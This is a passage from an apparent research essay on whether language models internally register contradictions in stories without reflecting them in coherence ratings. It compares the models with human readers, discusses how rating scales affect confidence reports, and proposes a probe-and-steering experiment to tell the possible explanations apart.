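Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, found similar failures among secondary school students. In one text, students read that superconductivity had been achieved only by cooling materials to very low temperatures, and later that it had been achieved by heating them. Otero and Kintsch suggest that some readers commit so strongly to their first interpretation that they suppress a later sentence that conflicts with it.

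People probably sometimes register a contradiction that they don't report. These experiments show the failure to report, while the evidence that readers register contradictions internally comes from reading times, mostly measured with other people and other texts. The experiments alone therefore don't show that the readers who missed a contradiction had registered it. But the combined evidence suggests that a gap between detection and report isn't unique to models, so the gap doesn't show that they lack an ability that people have.

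### Four explanations for the ratings

Models can report a good deal about the accuracy of their answers, which makes it hard to interpret the Mary study as showing that they generally lack the metacognition needed to turn an internal signal into a rating. A coherence rating is also a judgment about the story rather than a report on the model's own processing, so a model could estimate its own accuracy very well and still be bad at judging stories.

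Four other explanations do not require models to lack metacognition in general. The simplest is that perplexity and the probes may respond to an unexpected event or to the wording of the passage about Mary's diet, rather than to incoherence. The stories that explain the conflict away did not settle whether this is so. If the internal signal only reflects how unexpected the text is, the model should not lower its coherence rating because of it.

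The signal might instead be lost by the end of the story, where the probes were less accurate than at the target sentence. In that case, it couldn't affect the rating.

The model may also have the information but use the rating scale badly. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in answers to questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of these. When the scale ran from 60 to 100 instead, the models' ratings stayed near the top rather than spreading over the new range. Most models in the Mary study also gave ratings close to the top for both versions of a story.

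The scale affected how informative the confidence ratings were. In all seven models that Dai and Wang compared, a 0–20 scale gave a higher M-ratio than a 0–100 scale, for example 0.95 instead of 0.92 in GPT-5.2. A 0–5 scale gave the lowest. These values are not true M-ratios, because Dai and Wang calculated d' from confidence and correctness, the problem that led Cacioli to abandon the measure. But the unadjusted meta-d' values were also highest for the 0–20 scale. These results are for confidence ratings, so they may not apply to a seven-point coherence scale.

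Finally, the signal may be present where the model answers, but the computation that produces the rating may not use it. Similarly, models trained to play a board game could use its rules without being able to state them. The results on reasoning length suggest something similar for confidence, which a model can report when asked but often doesn't act on. Written reasoning could help if it prompts the model to check the right part of the story, even if the reasoning never uses the signal.

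An experiment could separate these explanations by running four tests on the same stories. It would use an open model and three versions of each story: one with the contradiction, one without it, and one that explains it away. In some trials, the story would end right after the cheeseburger. In others, the model would choose between two versions instead of giving a rating. The researchers would also find the direction in the model's activations that separates contradictory from coherent stories and strengthen it at the position where the model answers. As a control, they would do the same with a random direction.

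| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The signal is not about coherence | A probe trained on contradictory and coherent stories also flags the version that explains the conflict |
| The signal is lost by the end | Ratings differ when the story ends at the cheeseburger but not after the full story, and strengthening the signal restores the difference |
| The scale is used badly | The model picks out the contradictory version correctly but gives both versions nearly the same rating |
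| The signal is present but not used | A probe works where the model answers, but the model fails in both formats and strengthening the signal changes nothing |

The explanation may differ between models. Qwen2.5 7B rated the two versions almost the same, but its True/False answers may have been much more accurate, which would suggest that the rating scale was the problem. In the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe did much worse at the end of the story than at the target, and the model's responses were close to chance. This is consistent with the signal being lost by the end of the story, and written reasoning did not recover it.
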